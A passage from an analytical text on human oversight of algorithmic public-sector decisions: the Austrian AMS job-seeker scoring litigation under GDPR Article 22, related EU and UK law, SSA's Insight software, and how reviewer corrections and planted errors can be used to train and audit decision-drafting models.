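Participants saw a score or grade for each teacher, job applicant or borrower, which they could weigh against a few other facts. Like the Allegheny studies, these experiments therefore show little about how officials treat a finished draft. One tool in Snow's study wrote a two-page brief on each family, but the five people she interviewed about it had not started using it. Colorado's trial of drafted questions for benefit claimants came closer to testing this, but it did not use deliberate mistakes in the drafts to test who would notice them.

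Nevada could run such a test on its old appeals. The test would need a full day's files and a deadline to resemble real work. Some officials should write decisions from the same files without a draft, to show how many decisive documents people miss without one.

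## Austria's job-seeker scores and the European test of a human decision

The researchers in the Dutch experiments invented the cases, so they could measure how far people followed a score. Austrian courts had to decide how far staff in real job centres followed one, because the answer determines whether a score is lawful. The employment service won the five-year dispute in September 2025, long after it had deleted the system.

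### The prediction and the three groups

In 2016, Austria's Public Employment Service (Arbeitsmarktservice, or AMS) began developing a computer system to estimate each job seeker's chances of finding work. It called the system AMAS, from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the system used each person's age group, gender, country group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, earlier career, regional labour market and time registered with the service. The labour minister, Kocher (2021), told parliament that the model was based on whether past job seekers with the same combination of characteristics had since found work.

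The result put each person in one of three groups. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, give the thresholds and the support the service planned:

| Prospects | Prediction | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than a 66% chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months | Less, because the person will probably find work anyway |
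| Middle | Everyone else | The most |
| Low | Less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work in the next two years | Less from the service itself, with supervision by an outside organisation |

The service justified this by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people with the highest or lowest scores. People in the low group would still have had access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not to expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

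Miriam, an invented example, is a 52-year-old bookkeeper with a bad back who lives in a town where the largest employer has closed. The model gives her a 22 per cent chance of lasting work, so she falls into the low group and can't take the retraining course she wants. She has passed half the exams for a professional accounting qualification, but the model records education on a three-point scale that stops at a school-leaving diploma. It also has no data on motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

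Much of the public criticism concerned gender. In the example that the developers published, being a woman lowered the score, and caring duties counted only against women. Kocher argued that a probability can't discriminate and only reflects the discrimination already in the labour market. That is a fair defence of the score as a forecast, but the service also planned to use it to ration help. The effect on an individual woman would have depended on which threshold she was near. The deduction could move her from the high group to the middle one, where she would get more support, or from the middle to the low one, where she would lose access to expensive courses.

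Caseworkers, officially called advisers, could depart from the result. The AMS gave them a script for explaining to job seekers that nobody could alter the calculation, but that the caseworker's own view always counted for more and could be recorded as an additional classification. The software could not overwrite it later. Caseworkers also had to record any disagreement from the job seeker. There were exceptions. The AMS automatically put everyone up to the age of 18 in the middle group, because the law requires them to stay in education or training (AMS, 2019).

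In training slides, the AMS (2020) described the score as a "second opinion". But a second opinion usually comes after a first, and the service intended the score as a starting point for the caseworker's conversation with the job seeker.

### Article 22, element by element

The caseworker's role mattered in law because of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, and the EU Court of Justice treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ban covers a case only if all three of these elements are present:

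| Element | Meaning | In Miriam's case |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | Any act that affects the person enough, which can include calculating a probability | The 22 per cent figure, or her place in the low group |
| Based solely on automated processing, including profiling | No real human involvement; profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person | The computer calculates the figure, and the caseworker settles the group |
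| A legal effect, or a similarly significant one | For example, the automatic refusal of an online loan application | She can't take the course |

The second element causes the most difficulty. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, takes "solely" to mean that no relevant human decision-making step intervenes, but it is hard to say how much a person must do for the step to be relevant.

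The ban does not apply if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. A job centre would normally need such a law, because someone who depends on its support can hardly refuse consent freely. The law would have to contain safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision. Automated decisions based on health data, such as information about Miriam's bad back, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

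Article 22 therefore doesn't rule out automated job-seeker scores altogether. Austria's parliament could have authorised them, with safeguards. Without such a law, the service's case depended on showing that caseworkers made the decisions.

### The ban of August 2020

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, prohibited the system on 16 August 2020. The ban would take effect on 1 January 2021 unless the service found a proper legal basis by then. Caseworkers everywhere would have had to start using the system that same day.

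The authority objected mainly that the employment service's statute described its tasks in general terms and did not mention profiling. It said that combining ordinary facts about a person into a forecast produced "informational added value", and it wanted parliament to approve this expressly. It also saw a breach of Article 22. Internal guidelines gave caseworkers the final decision, but nobody outside the service could enforce those guidelines, and some caseworkers might rely on the score alone. The authority thought shorter consultations made this more likely.

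On 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against the authority, lifted the ban. It read "solely" in Article 22 literally, so the article covered only decisions made without any human intervention. The court thought that caseworkers who routinely adopted the scores would be failing to follow the rules for using the system, but that this would not make the system itself unlawful.

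That distinction is hard to accept because the service wanted the score partly to save time. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a study of the Austrian model, one aim was for caseworkers to assess people's needs accurately in the shortest possible time so that they could process more cases. When an agency introduces a tool to speed up assessments, it can foresee that caseworkers will routinely accept the results, and a court can reasonably consider this when judging whether the tool is lawful.

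The authority appealed. The service had to reset its guidelines and could not use the system in the meantime, although it had won.

### When a score is already the decision

The appeal was still pending on 7 December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

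The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

The Court's reasoning depends partly on the number of parties. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The bank would owe her one, but it usually doesn't know how the score works. The Court read Article 22 broadly to close this gap.

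At the Austrian job centres, the same agency calculated the score and decided on support, so there was no such gap. The Supreme Administrative Court nevertheless applied the ruling to them on 21 December 2023. This seems right, because an agency shouldn't be able to avoid the rule by keeping its scoring in-house, and the effect on Miriam is the same.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected the authority's main objection. It held that the employment service's statute set out clearly enough which data the service could use and for what tasks, and that parliament didn't have to name every method. But it annulled the 2020 ruling. The 22 per cent figure would itself be a decision if it was decisive in choosing Miriam's group and the group significantly affected her. A caseworker's formal power to choose another group would not change that, just as the bank's power to lend did not stop SCHUFA's score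 from counting as a decision.

The service had pointed to its training and instructions. The court accepted that these might show caseworkers didn't rely *exclusively* on the score, but the score could still be decisive. Nobody had established what else the caseworkers considered, or how much weight they gave it. The court sent the case back for a hearing on those facts, and remarked that the service's statute evidently did not authorise an automated decision of this kind.

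### The service wins too late

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found for the employment service again, this time on the new test. As PPC Land reports, it relied on these arrangements:

- A caseworker always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their prospects.
- Training taught caseworkers to look for things the model left out, such as debts or further qualifications.
- Caseworkers could read an explanation of each classification, and someone in every regional office could check a doubtful one.
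- The service tracked how often caseworkers changed the result, so that it could step in if they accepted everything.
- Each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

The court concluded that caseworkers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in each case, so their involvement was real and the score was not decisive.

These arrangements are good, and better than anything Nevada or the Home Office has described, but they exist mostly on paper. The system had run only as a pilot, and the court found "no indications" that caseworkers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. Such indications would have to come from records of what caseworkers did, but by then the service had deleted everything connected with the system, as the ban required, so the most useful evidence had presumably gone. Kocher's figures show about €76,000 spent on training since 2019,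 but little about its effect. He also told parliament that no experts had reviewed the model before the pilot and that the service had planned to evaluate it only after the national launch.

In SCHUFA, the EU Court repeated the principle that whoever is responsible for using personal data must be able to show that the use is lawful. A finding based on missing evidence is also hard to reconcile with that principle, under which the service had to prove that its caseworkers made up their own minds. The Austrian court could reply that it was reviewing a ban, and that an authority imposing a ban should have evidence too.

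The court did not allow an ordinary appeal. The authority could still file an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), but no such appeal is publicly known. Eurofound also describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, although the tool was no longer in use. The service's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the system, and that today one would probably use AI instead of "the regression calculations of that time" (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*).

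### One change in 200 and one in five

Override counts can mislead, though a job centre that wants to pass the Austrian test will be tempted to use them. Suppose Anna and Bernd each classify 400 job seekers a year with the score on the screen. Anna changes 2 of the computer's classifications, or 1 in 200, and Bernd changes 80, or 1 in 5. It could be wrong to conclude from these rates that Anna approves the scores automatically or that Bernd judges cases independently.

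Anna may interview each person and write down her own view before she opens the score. If the two then agree 398 times, the score has not determined any of her decisions, and Article 22 does not apply to her work. Or she may click "accept" while the next person waits outside. She would have 2 overrides either way, so the count can't show which way she worked.

Bernd's 80 changes might fall like this:

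| Computer's group | Job seekers | Changed by Bernd |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 50 |
| Middle | 220 | 30 |
| Low | 60 | 0 |

Perhaps Bernd moves people up or down when they argue with him, and people with low scores have stopped arguing. He would then override 20 per cent of scores overall, but everyone with a low score would stay in the low group. In SCHUFA, too, a bad score nearly always led to a refusal. If Miriam is one of the 60, the computer has in effect decided her case, even though Bernd overrode it for somebody else. Article 22 protects individuals, so a court would have to ask what happened in her case.

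The service could have measured the score's influence during its pilot by hiding it for some cases. For example, Anna might classify 400 people without the score and choose the same group as the computer for 320 of them. With the score visible, she might keep the computer's group in 398 of 400 similar cases. The score would then seem to have changed about 78 classifications, nearly 1 in 5. If she had instead matched the computer 396 times without seeing the score, her low override rate would be harmless.

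Even this would not show whether the score made her classifications better, since it may have corrected her in most of the 78 cases. Article 22 is about who decides, so an agency could breach it when a caseworker sensibly defers to an excellent model and comply when a caseworker overrides the model for bad reasons. An agency that watched only the count could easily encourage such overrides.

### Polish overrides and Danish opinions

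From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. The computer combined data such as age and length of unemployment with answers from an interview. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

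On its own, that rate is as ambiguous as Anna's. A clerk who typed in the answers could also influence the profile beforehand, which would not show up as a change. But Polish clerks reportedly said they left profiles alone because they had no time to think about them, feared trouble with their superiors or believed the computer was objective. Those explanations make the low rate look much more like deference than agreement. An Austrian court with similar testimony could hardly have found "no indications" that the score was decisive.

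Poland's Constitutional Tribunal decided the matter on a different ground. In 2018 it objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, set out which data the profiling used, and the government abolished the system in 2019. The Austrian authority's main objection in 2020 was similar, but the Austrian court did not accept it, though the two countries' statutes differed.

Danish research shows what caseworkers may want from such a tool. Denmark's labour market agency has built a model that predicts which newly unemployed people are at risk of long-term unemployment. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop in 2019 with about 35 caseworkers from various public services, followed by five interviews at two job centres, some telephone interviews and nine hours of observation.

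The caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and neither they nor the unemployed people clearly understood its purpose. The caseworkers did think AI might help them persuade managers that a case needed extra money, or support their choice of programme when they explained it to the person concerned. In Miriam's case, a Danish-style risk score might be what her caseworker needed to get her the course. The caseworker would then keep the score because it was useful, and an auditor who counted overrides would count that as agreement with the score.

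Flügge and colleagues also found that casework is more collective than the files suggest. A system records a decision under one caseworker's name, but that person has relied on doctors' letters and on colleagues' notes and advice. Earlier research found that Danish job centre staff also drew on more than 20 IT systems. This complicates the legal test, which depends on whether a human considered the case. A caseworker may add little to a file because colleagues have already added to it. The sample is small and the participants had volunteered for a workshop on AI, so the study is better evidence of how the work is organised than of how most caseworkers feel.

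### What Miriam could ask about her score

If Article 22 applies, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in an Austrian case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Küçüksu and Olsen compare the ruling with the Danish duty to give reasons.

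The Court held that the customer was entitled to know which of their data the company had used and how, in a form they could understand. A mathematical formula or a complete description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to give the information to the authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to the information.

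The ruling gives people something to check. Miriam, for example, might be told that with no health impairment her figure would have been 29 per cent, which would have put her in the middle group. She could then ask the doctor whether her back really limits her at a desk.

Enforcement can still take years. On 28 May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to a credit agency that had told someone too little about its scoring. The complaint dated from December 2018, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

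The right also depends on the test that the employment service passed. Because a human made the real decision and the score was not decisive, the service would not have owed Miriam this explanation under Article 22. Karen Lund lost a right for the same reason. Miriam could still have asked for a copy of her data, including the score, and her caseworker could have shown her the explanation on the screen.

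### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers and public bodies to make proper human oversight possible before a decision is made, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR is used afterwards to check whether a human really decided.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A benefit score like the Dutch one clearly belongs there. A score used to allocate job-centre support probably does too, although it is debatable whether a retraining course is essential. A supplier can sometimes avoid the high-risk classification by showing that its tool only does preparatory work, but not if the tool profiles people.

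Article 14 covers design, so it mainly concerns the supplier. Whoever oversees the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Article 26 requires the body that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The body must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike the GDPR right, this doesn't depend on whether the decision was solely automated, so Miriam could use it even if her caseworker had thought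 hard about her case.

The duties have gaps. Article 26 does not mention time, without which competence and authority are of little use to someone with a full waiting room. And being aware of automation bias is not the same as resisting it. An agency could satisfy both articles with a good training course and a visible "override" button, and still have clerks who change 1 profile in 200 because they are afraid of their managers. (Ben Green, whose case for institutional oversight comes later, argues that such duties ask the impossible of the people who carry them out.)

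The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but recent amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The Act might not have covered the Austrian model, because it applies only to AI and some lawyers think a traditional regression is too simple to count. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI.

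Article 22 may also change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and other laws (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would keep the word "solely", so the argument about caseworkers would continue.

### Regulators' guidance and the British reform

In joint guidelines of 2018, Europe's data protection authorities tried to define real involvement and warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement" to escape Article 22. Their test depends mostly on the reviewer's authority, competence and use of the data, much like the one Sales suggests for British public law. The Austrian caseworkers met this test on paper.

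The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, sets a more demanding standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. Anna might fail this test even if she worked conscientiously, because someone who agrees with the computer in 398 of 400 cases has little chance to improve decisions. To meet the standard, an agency would need evidence that its caseworkers' changes were better than the scores they replaced, and the Austrian service had never collected any.

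The EDPS also proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decision and add safeguards. That would avoid a five-year dispute over the meaning of "decisive". But the document expressly offers no legal interpretation, so Miriam could not rely on it in court.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote the idea of meaningful involvement into statute. It replaced the British version of Article 22 and introduced the safeguards that took effect in February 2026. Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision has to consider how far profiling produced it, which is consistent with the SCHUFA ruling. British courts may take that European ruling into account but don't have to follow it. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

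The reform also generally allows solely automated decisions, provided the organisation offers those safeguards, whereas the old law generally forbade them unless an exception applied. The old restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a British Miriam would still have some protection because information about her back is health data.

This gives a British agency less reason to pretend that a person decided, since it can often automate openly and offer the safeguards. An agency with a weak human check might even do better by its applicants that way. But the agency is the first to judge whether its human check is meaningful, and so whether it owes the safeguards at all. (Lawyers challenging the Home Office's asylum summaries rely mostly on public law instead, because a caseworker still writes the decision.)

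### Who answers for the result

Kocher told parliament that, under the Austrian system, caseworkers remained responsible for judging a job seeker's chances. This may be right as a description of their job, but data protection law, in the form of the GDPR, makes the "controller" answerable. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, which is normally the organisation.

In a case from October 2025, a clinic's head of security bypassed the clinic's own procedure and sent an emergency patient's health data straight to the police. The Datenschutzbehörde reports that the Federal Administrative Court held the clinic's operator responsible. Employees are not normally controllers, and this one had not been acting for private purposes. By the same logic, an employment service would be responsible for caseworkers who clicked "accept" against their instructions. The 2020 ruling, which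 treated such behaviour as a separate matter, therefore looks even weaker.

Suppliers can be answerable too. In 2024 a consumer complained about both the Austrian credit agency KSV1870 and an energy company that had used its score, and the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided the case the following year. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the consumer's score for use in automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Synthesis Forschung, by contrast, built a model that the employment service then used for its own purposes, so a complaint from Miriam would have gone to the service.

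| Law | Caseworker | Agency | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Not normally, unless they use the data for private purposes | Yes, as controller | Yes, if it produces decisive scores for others; otherwise mainly for handling data as instructed |
| AI Act | No duties of their own | Yes, for choosing, training and supporting the people who oversee the system, and for monitoring it | Yes, for a design that people can oversee |
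| UK reform | Not normally | Yes, as controller, including for the judgement that human involvement is meaningful | Depends on its role, as under the GDPR |

None of these laws places much legal responsibility on the person who signs the decision. A caseworker can still be disciplined at work and still has to explain Miriam's classification to her. But if the agency gave the caseworker eight minutes and a score, the law generally holds the agency responsible, which seems fair.

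The consequences for agencies vary by country. The Dutch authority could fine the finance ministry over its benefits department, but Austrian law does not let the Datenschutzbehörde fine public bodies. It can order them to stop, which was also expensive in this case. Kopf told reporters that deleting the system had destroyed almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million, five years before a court decided that the service had acted lawfully.

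## Using reviewers' corrections to improve the system

The Austrian employment service planned to track how often caseworkers changed a score, but it never collected evidence that their changes were right. In the 2000s, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) began recording what its reviewers found wrong with disability decisions. SSA used the records first to train staff and later to build software called Insight. Insight checks decisions that people write, the reverse of the arrangement in Nevada.

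### From returned decisions to training and software

SSA received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016, and almost 700,000 went on to the hearing stage, as Engstrom, Ho and colleagues report in *Government by Algorithm* (2020). The caseworker at this stage is an administrative law judge, who hears the claimant, tells a decision writer what the decision should contain, and then reviews and signs the writer's draft. A claimant who loses can go to the Appeals Council, the agency's last level of review, and then to a federal court. Either can send the case back for a new decision.

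Some judges granted more than 90 per cent of claims and others fewer than 10 per cent, so SSA had good reason to look for errors. But the Appeals Council's analysts used to describe the faults they found in free text, which nobody could easily count. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, describe what the appeals office did about this. (Glaze created Insight and a co-author, Gerald Ray, helped run the office, so they know the system well but are not neutral about it.)

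1. Staff turned the disability rules into a decision tree that covers about 2,000 types of decision.
2. Analysts answered set questions about each decision they reviewed, and recorded why a case went back.
3. Staff counted the reasons by hearing office and by court, and shaded the tables so that frequent errors stood out.
4. They wrote training material on the common errors and proposed clearer wording for rules that people kept misreading. The procedures manual alone went through hundreds of changes.
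5. Developers used the agency's case records to find suitable old decisions, which experts labelled as examples for the software to learn from.

Much of the benefit could therefore come before any AI is introduced. Glaze and colleagues report that nearly all the errors were unintentional, and probably came from shortcuts that usually led to the right result. If only one office takes a bad shortcut, its staff need training, but if every office takes it, the rule may be unclear. A model trained on those decisions would learn the same misreading of the rule.

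The time new appeals staff needed to become fully productive fell from 18 months to five, and the office closed 161 cases per employee in 2017, up from 94 in 2009. The office had also set productivity targets and reorganised the work, so these figures can't show how much the coded reasons contributed. Federal courts sent back about 48 per cent of the disability cases they decided between 2014 and 2020, about the same share as in earlier decades. The lack of improvement is disappointing, though courts see only the cases that claimants think are worth suing over.

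### What Insight checks

Insight reads a decision, looks up the agency's data on the claimant and warns of possible errors. It has more than 30 types of warning, which SSA calls quality flags. Suppose a draft finds that a former roofer can lift no more than ten pounds but could still work as a warehouse packer. Insight compares the lifting limit with the strength requirement listed for that job in a government dictionary of occupations, and flags the contradiction. Other flags catch a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist, or an age rule that doesn't fit the claimant's date of birth. Insight doesn't suggest corrections, so in the roofer's case the writer has to work out whether the lifting limit or the job is wrong.

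Some flags follow fixed rules and others use simple statistical models. Developers included a flag only if it was more than 80 per cent accurate, which still allows many false alarms. Better models need more labelled decisions, and these are expensive because only a lawyer who knows disability law can judge, for example, whether a decision gave a doctor's opinion enough weight. Some flags also rely on a dictionary of occupations that the government last updated in the late 1990s, so a flag can apply it correctly and still be wrong about the job as it exists now.

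Insight works from the decision and the case data, so it might not flag a draft that ignored a cardiologist's letter. Engstrom and colleagues worry that writers will come to rely on Insight and overlook errors it has no flag for. This would harm the feedback as well as the claimant, because developers need people to find and record such errors before they can build flags for them.

### What the audit found

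SSA gave Insight to all appeals staff in August 2017 and to decision writers nationwide by September 2018. The main evidence on its effects is in SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). The audit cites an internal study of about 50,000 appeals-level cases:

| | Analysts using Insight | Analysts not using it |
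|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases that came back to the analyst over quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also took 4.7 fewer days per case. These results are promising, but analysts chose when to use Insight, and did so 55 to 60 per cent of the time. Careful analysts may have been more likely to use it, or analysts may have used it on cases that suited it. A higher count of recorded errors could include false alarms that analysts accepted. The officials who returned cases used Insight themselves about a quarter of the time, so some of them were checking an analyst's work against the same flags. SSA could have avoided most of these doubts by choosing at random which cases got the software.

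The evidence from hearing offices is weaker. SSA had expected Insight to reduce how many decisions the Appeals Council sent back, but SSA tracked only how often writers used the software and which flags came up. The inspector general therefore could not tell whether Insight had improved decisions there. SSA agreed to develop better measures. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and returned cases as limited.

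Of the 274 users who answered the inspector general's survey, 80 per cent considered the flags accurate and 30 per cent said the software made them faster. Insight also let users report a bad flag to its developers, but SSA called users' response "fairly minimal". The Home Office's inbox for faulty asylum summaries also drew little response. People with a queue of cases will rarely stop to improve the software, so an agency has to learn mainly from what they do in their ordinary work.

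SSA (2024) still listed Insight in its inventory of AI uses, and a federal data catalogue entry for *INSIGHT* dates from March 2025.

### What each correction can teach

When a model drafts decisions, as in Nevada, every review leaves a trace that developers could use. (The Home Office's summary tool, by contrast, does not learn from its users.) The traces differ a great deal in what they reveal:

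| What happens | What developers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer approves the draft | The reviewer let it through | Whether the reviewer opened the file |
| A reviewer edits it | The reviewer preferred the new text | Whether the edit fixed an error or a matter of taste |
| A reviewer overrides it and gives reasons | What the reviewer thought was wrong | Whether the reviewer was right |
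| A reviewer chooses between two drafts | Which one the reviewer preferred | Whether either was correct |
| An appeal body reverses the decision | Someone outside the original office rejected the outcome | How many similar decisions nobody appealed |

Sending a case back is also different from reversing it. Between 2014 and 2020, federal courts reversed about 2 per cent of disability cases outright, far fewer than they sent back. When they found a fault in a decision, then, they usually did not award the benefit. A developer who labelled every returned refusal as a case that SSA should have granted would be training the model on conclusions the courts had not reached.

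### Turning an edit into training data

Developers commonly learn from choices with a preference model, which gives every draft a score. The chance that a reviewer prefers draft A to draft B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If drafts A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a reviewer will prefer A is 50 per cent. This rises to 73 per cent if A scores one point higher and 88 per cent if it scores two points higher. The developer takes pairs of drafts that reviewers have already chosen between and adjusts the scoring to make those choices as likely as possible. The developer can then train the drafting model on other cases to write drafts that score well.

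A reviewer who edits a draft creates a pair of preferred and rejected texts without extra work. Suppose Karen Lund's caseworker finds the specialist's letter and rewrites the model's refusal as a grant. The system can store the grant as the preferred text and the refusal as the rejected one.

It also has to store the letter. If the training pair contains only the one-page summary the model was given, the model learns to grant a claim that the summary doesn't support. The next applicant with a thin summary might then get a favourable draft for no good reason, or one that cites an invented letter.

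Edits also usually combine several changes. Lund's caseworker may have changed the outcome, corrected the name of the hospital and cut two pompous sentences. Comparing the draft with the edited version doesn't show which change mattered, and if most edits in the office concern style, the model will mainly learn style. Developers could help by asking the caseworker to tick whether an edit changed the outcome, the facts, the law or only the wording.

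When a reviewer approves a draft, the preference model has no rejected text to compare it with. Developers can still use approved drafts as examples to imitate, but the quality of these examples depends on how well reviewers checked them.

### A log with 94 per cent approval

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers fix 40 of the wrong drafts and miss 60. They also change 20 correct drafts into wrong decisions.

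| Draft | Reviewer | Number | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Approves it | 880 | Correct |
| Correct | Spoils it | 20 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Fixes it | 40 | Correct |
| Wrong | Approves it | 60 | Wrong |

The log contains 940 approvals and 60 overrides. The model is right 90 per cent of the time, but a manager could easily take the approvals to mean that it is right 94 per cent of the time. The final decisions are a little better than the model's, with 80 wrong instead of 100. If the office trains the next version on approved drafts, it will include the 60 missed errors as examples of good work, contributing to the feedback loop that worried the Copenhagen group.

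Giving the overrides more weight because a person clearly thought about those cases would make things worse here. A third of the overrides are wrong, compared with about 6 per cent of the approvals. Counting each override four times would raise the share of wrong examples in the training data from 8 to 12 per cent, above the model's own error rate. Using only preference pairs would keep out the 60 missed errors, but 20 of the 60 pairs would still rank the wrong decision higher, and the model would learn nothing about the errors that reviewers miss.

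The errors reviewers miss may well be the worst ones to leave uncorrected. Reviewers are more likely to notice a wrong date than to notice that a letter is missing. Suppose retraining removes every error they noticed, leaving only the 60 they can't see. If reviewers still turn 20 good drafts into wrong decisions, every figure in the log improves, with approval rising from 94 to 98 per cent, but the number of wrong decisions stays at 80 and applicants are no better off.

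### Finding the errors that reviewers missed

An office can estimate the missing figure by taking a random sample of approved drafts and having a second reviewer decide the same cases without seeing the draft or the signed decision. A third person can settle any disagreements. Suppose 13 of 200 approvals turn out to be wrong. The true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 per cent, which is imprecise but far better than assuming it is zero. At two hours a case, the check takes 400 hours. The office also needs to check overrides this way to discover the 20 spoiled drafts.

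Having another model do the second review would be much cheaper, and current models might do it well. But agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right if they make the same mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by topic, using eight different set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' label. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but an office that took unanimity as proof would not have checked any of them.

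Yorke also tried keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed. Accuracy appeared to rise from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no answer had changed. An agency would overstate its model's accuracy in the same way if it dropped cases from its tests because nobody could agree on the right label.

SSA has used a simpler way to protect a label, by hiding the prediction from the officials who decide the case. One of its models estimated which claimants waiting for a hearing would probably win, and moved them up the queue. The model identified 10 per cent of cases as likely to receive a full award, and Engstrom and colleagues report that officials granted significantly fewer. If the officials had seen the predictions, they might have granted more of those claims, and the model would have looked more accurate than it was.

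### Planting errors

A second review can find errors in the approved drafts. To measure how well its reviewers catch errors, an office can also slip drafts with known errors into the ordinary queue. Airports do something similar when they project images of imaginary weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Unlike the trial suggested earlier for Nevada's old appeals, planted drafts test reviewers during their ordinary work.

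Suppose the office plants 50 wrong drafts and reviewers catch 20 of them, or 40 per cent. If they also fixed 40 genuine errors in the same period, the model probably made about 100 (40 ÷ 0.4). With only 50 planted drafts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent, so the total could lie between about 75 and 145. If the office mistakenly counted all 60 overrides as genuine corrections, including the 20 planted errors, it would estimate 150 errors.

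The estimate also depends on planting the right kind of error. Reviewers who catch every misspelt name may still miss all omitted correspondence, so the planted drafts should copy faults found through appeals and second reviews. The office must make these drafts from copies of closed cases and block their release, since someone could otherwise be refused a benefit because of a forgotten test. It must also keep the drafts out of the training data.

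Staff may reasonably resent being tested in secret, so managers can tell them that the queue contains planted errors without revealing which drafts contain them. Glaze and colleagues suggest that agencies which log their employees' work could promise not to use the data in performance reviews. That seems wise here too, because reviewers who fear a bad mark for missing an error can easily protect themselves by changing more drafts, and some of those changes will spoil good decisions.

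### Reasons and appeals

With a short list of coded reasons like the one SSA's analysts used, developers can see whether a reviewer found a wrong fact, an overlooked document, a misapplied rule or an unusual circumstance. A page reference lets them check the reason. If Lund's caseworker records "specialist's letter, page 41, missing from summary", the developer knows that the summary needs fixing and that the drafting model may have worked correctly. Without the reason, the developer sees only that a refusal became a grant, and might retrain the wrong part.

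The list needs an "other" box with room for a sentence, because a fixed set of codes can't describe an error nobody has thought of. If reviewers begin to describe the same error there repeatedly, it probably needs its own code.

Appeal outcomes deserve more weight than quick approvals, since both sides have usually had a chance to argue and the reviewer has a reason to examine the file. But they cover only people who appeal. Suppose the 80 wrong decisions consist of 50 wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful grants. Nobody who wrongly received a benefit will appeal. If ten of the 50 people wrongly refused appeal and eight win, the appeals reveal 8 of the 80 errors, all refusals. A model trained heavily on those eight cases may grant benefits too readily, and it will learn nothing from the 40 wrongly refused people who did not appeal.

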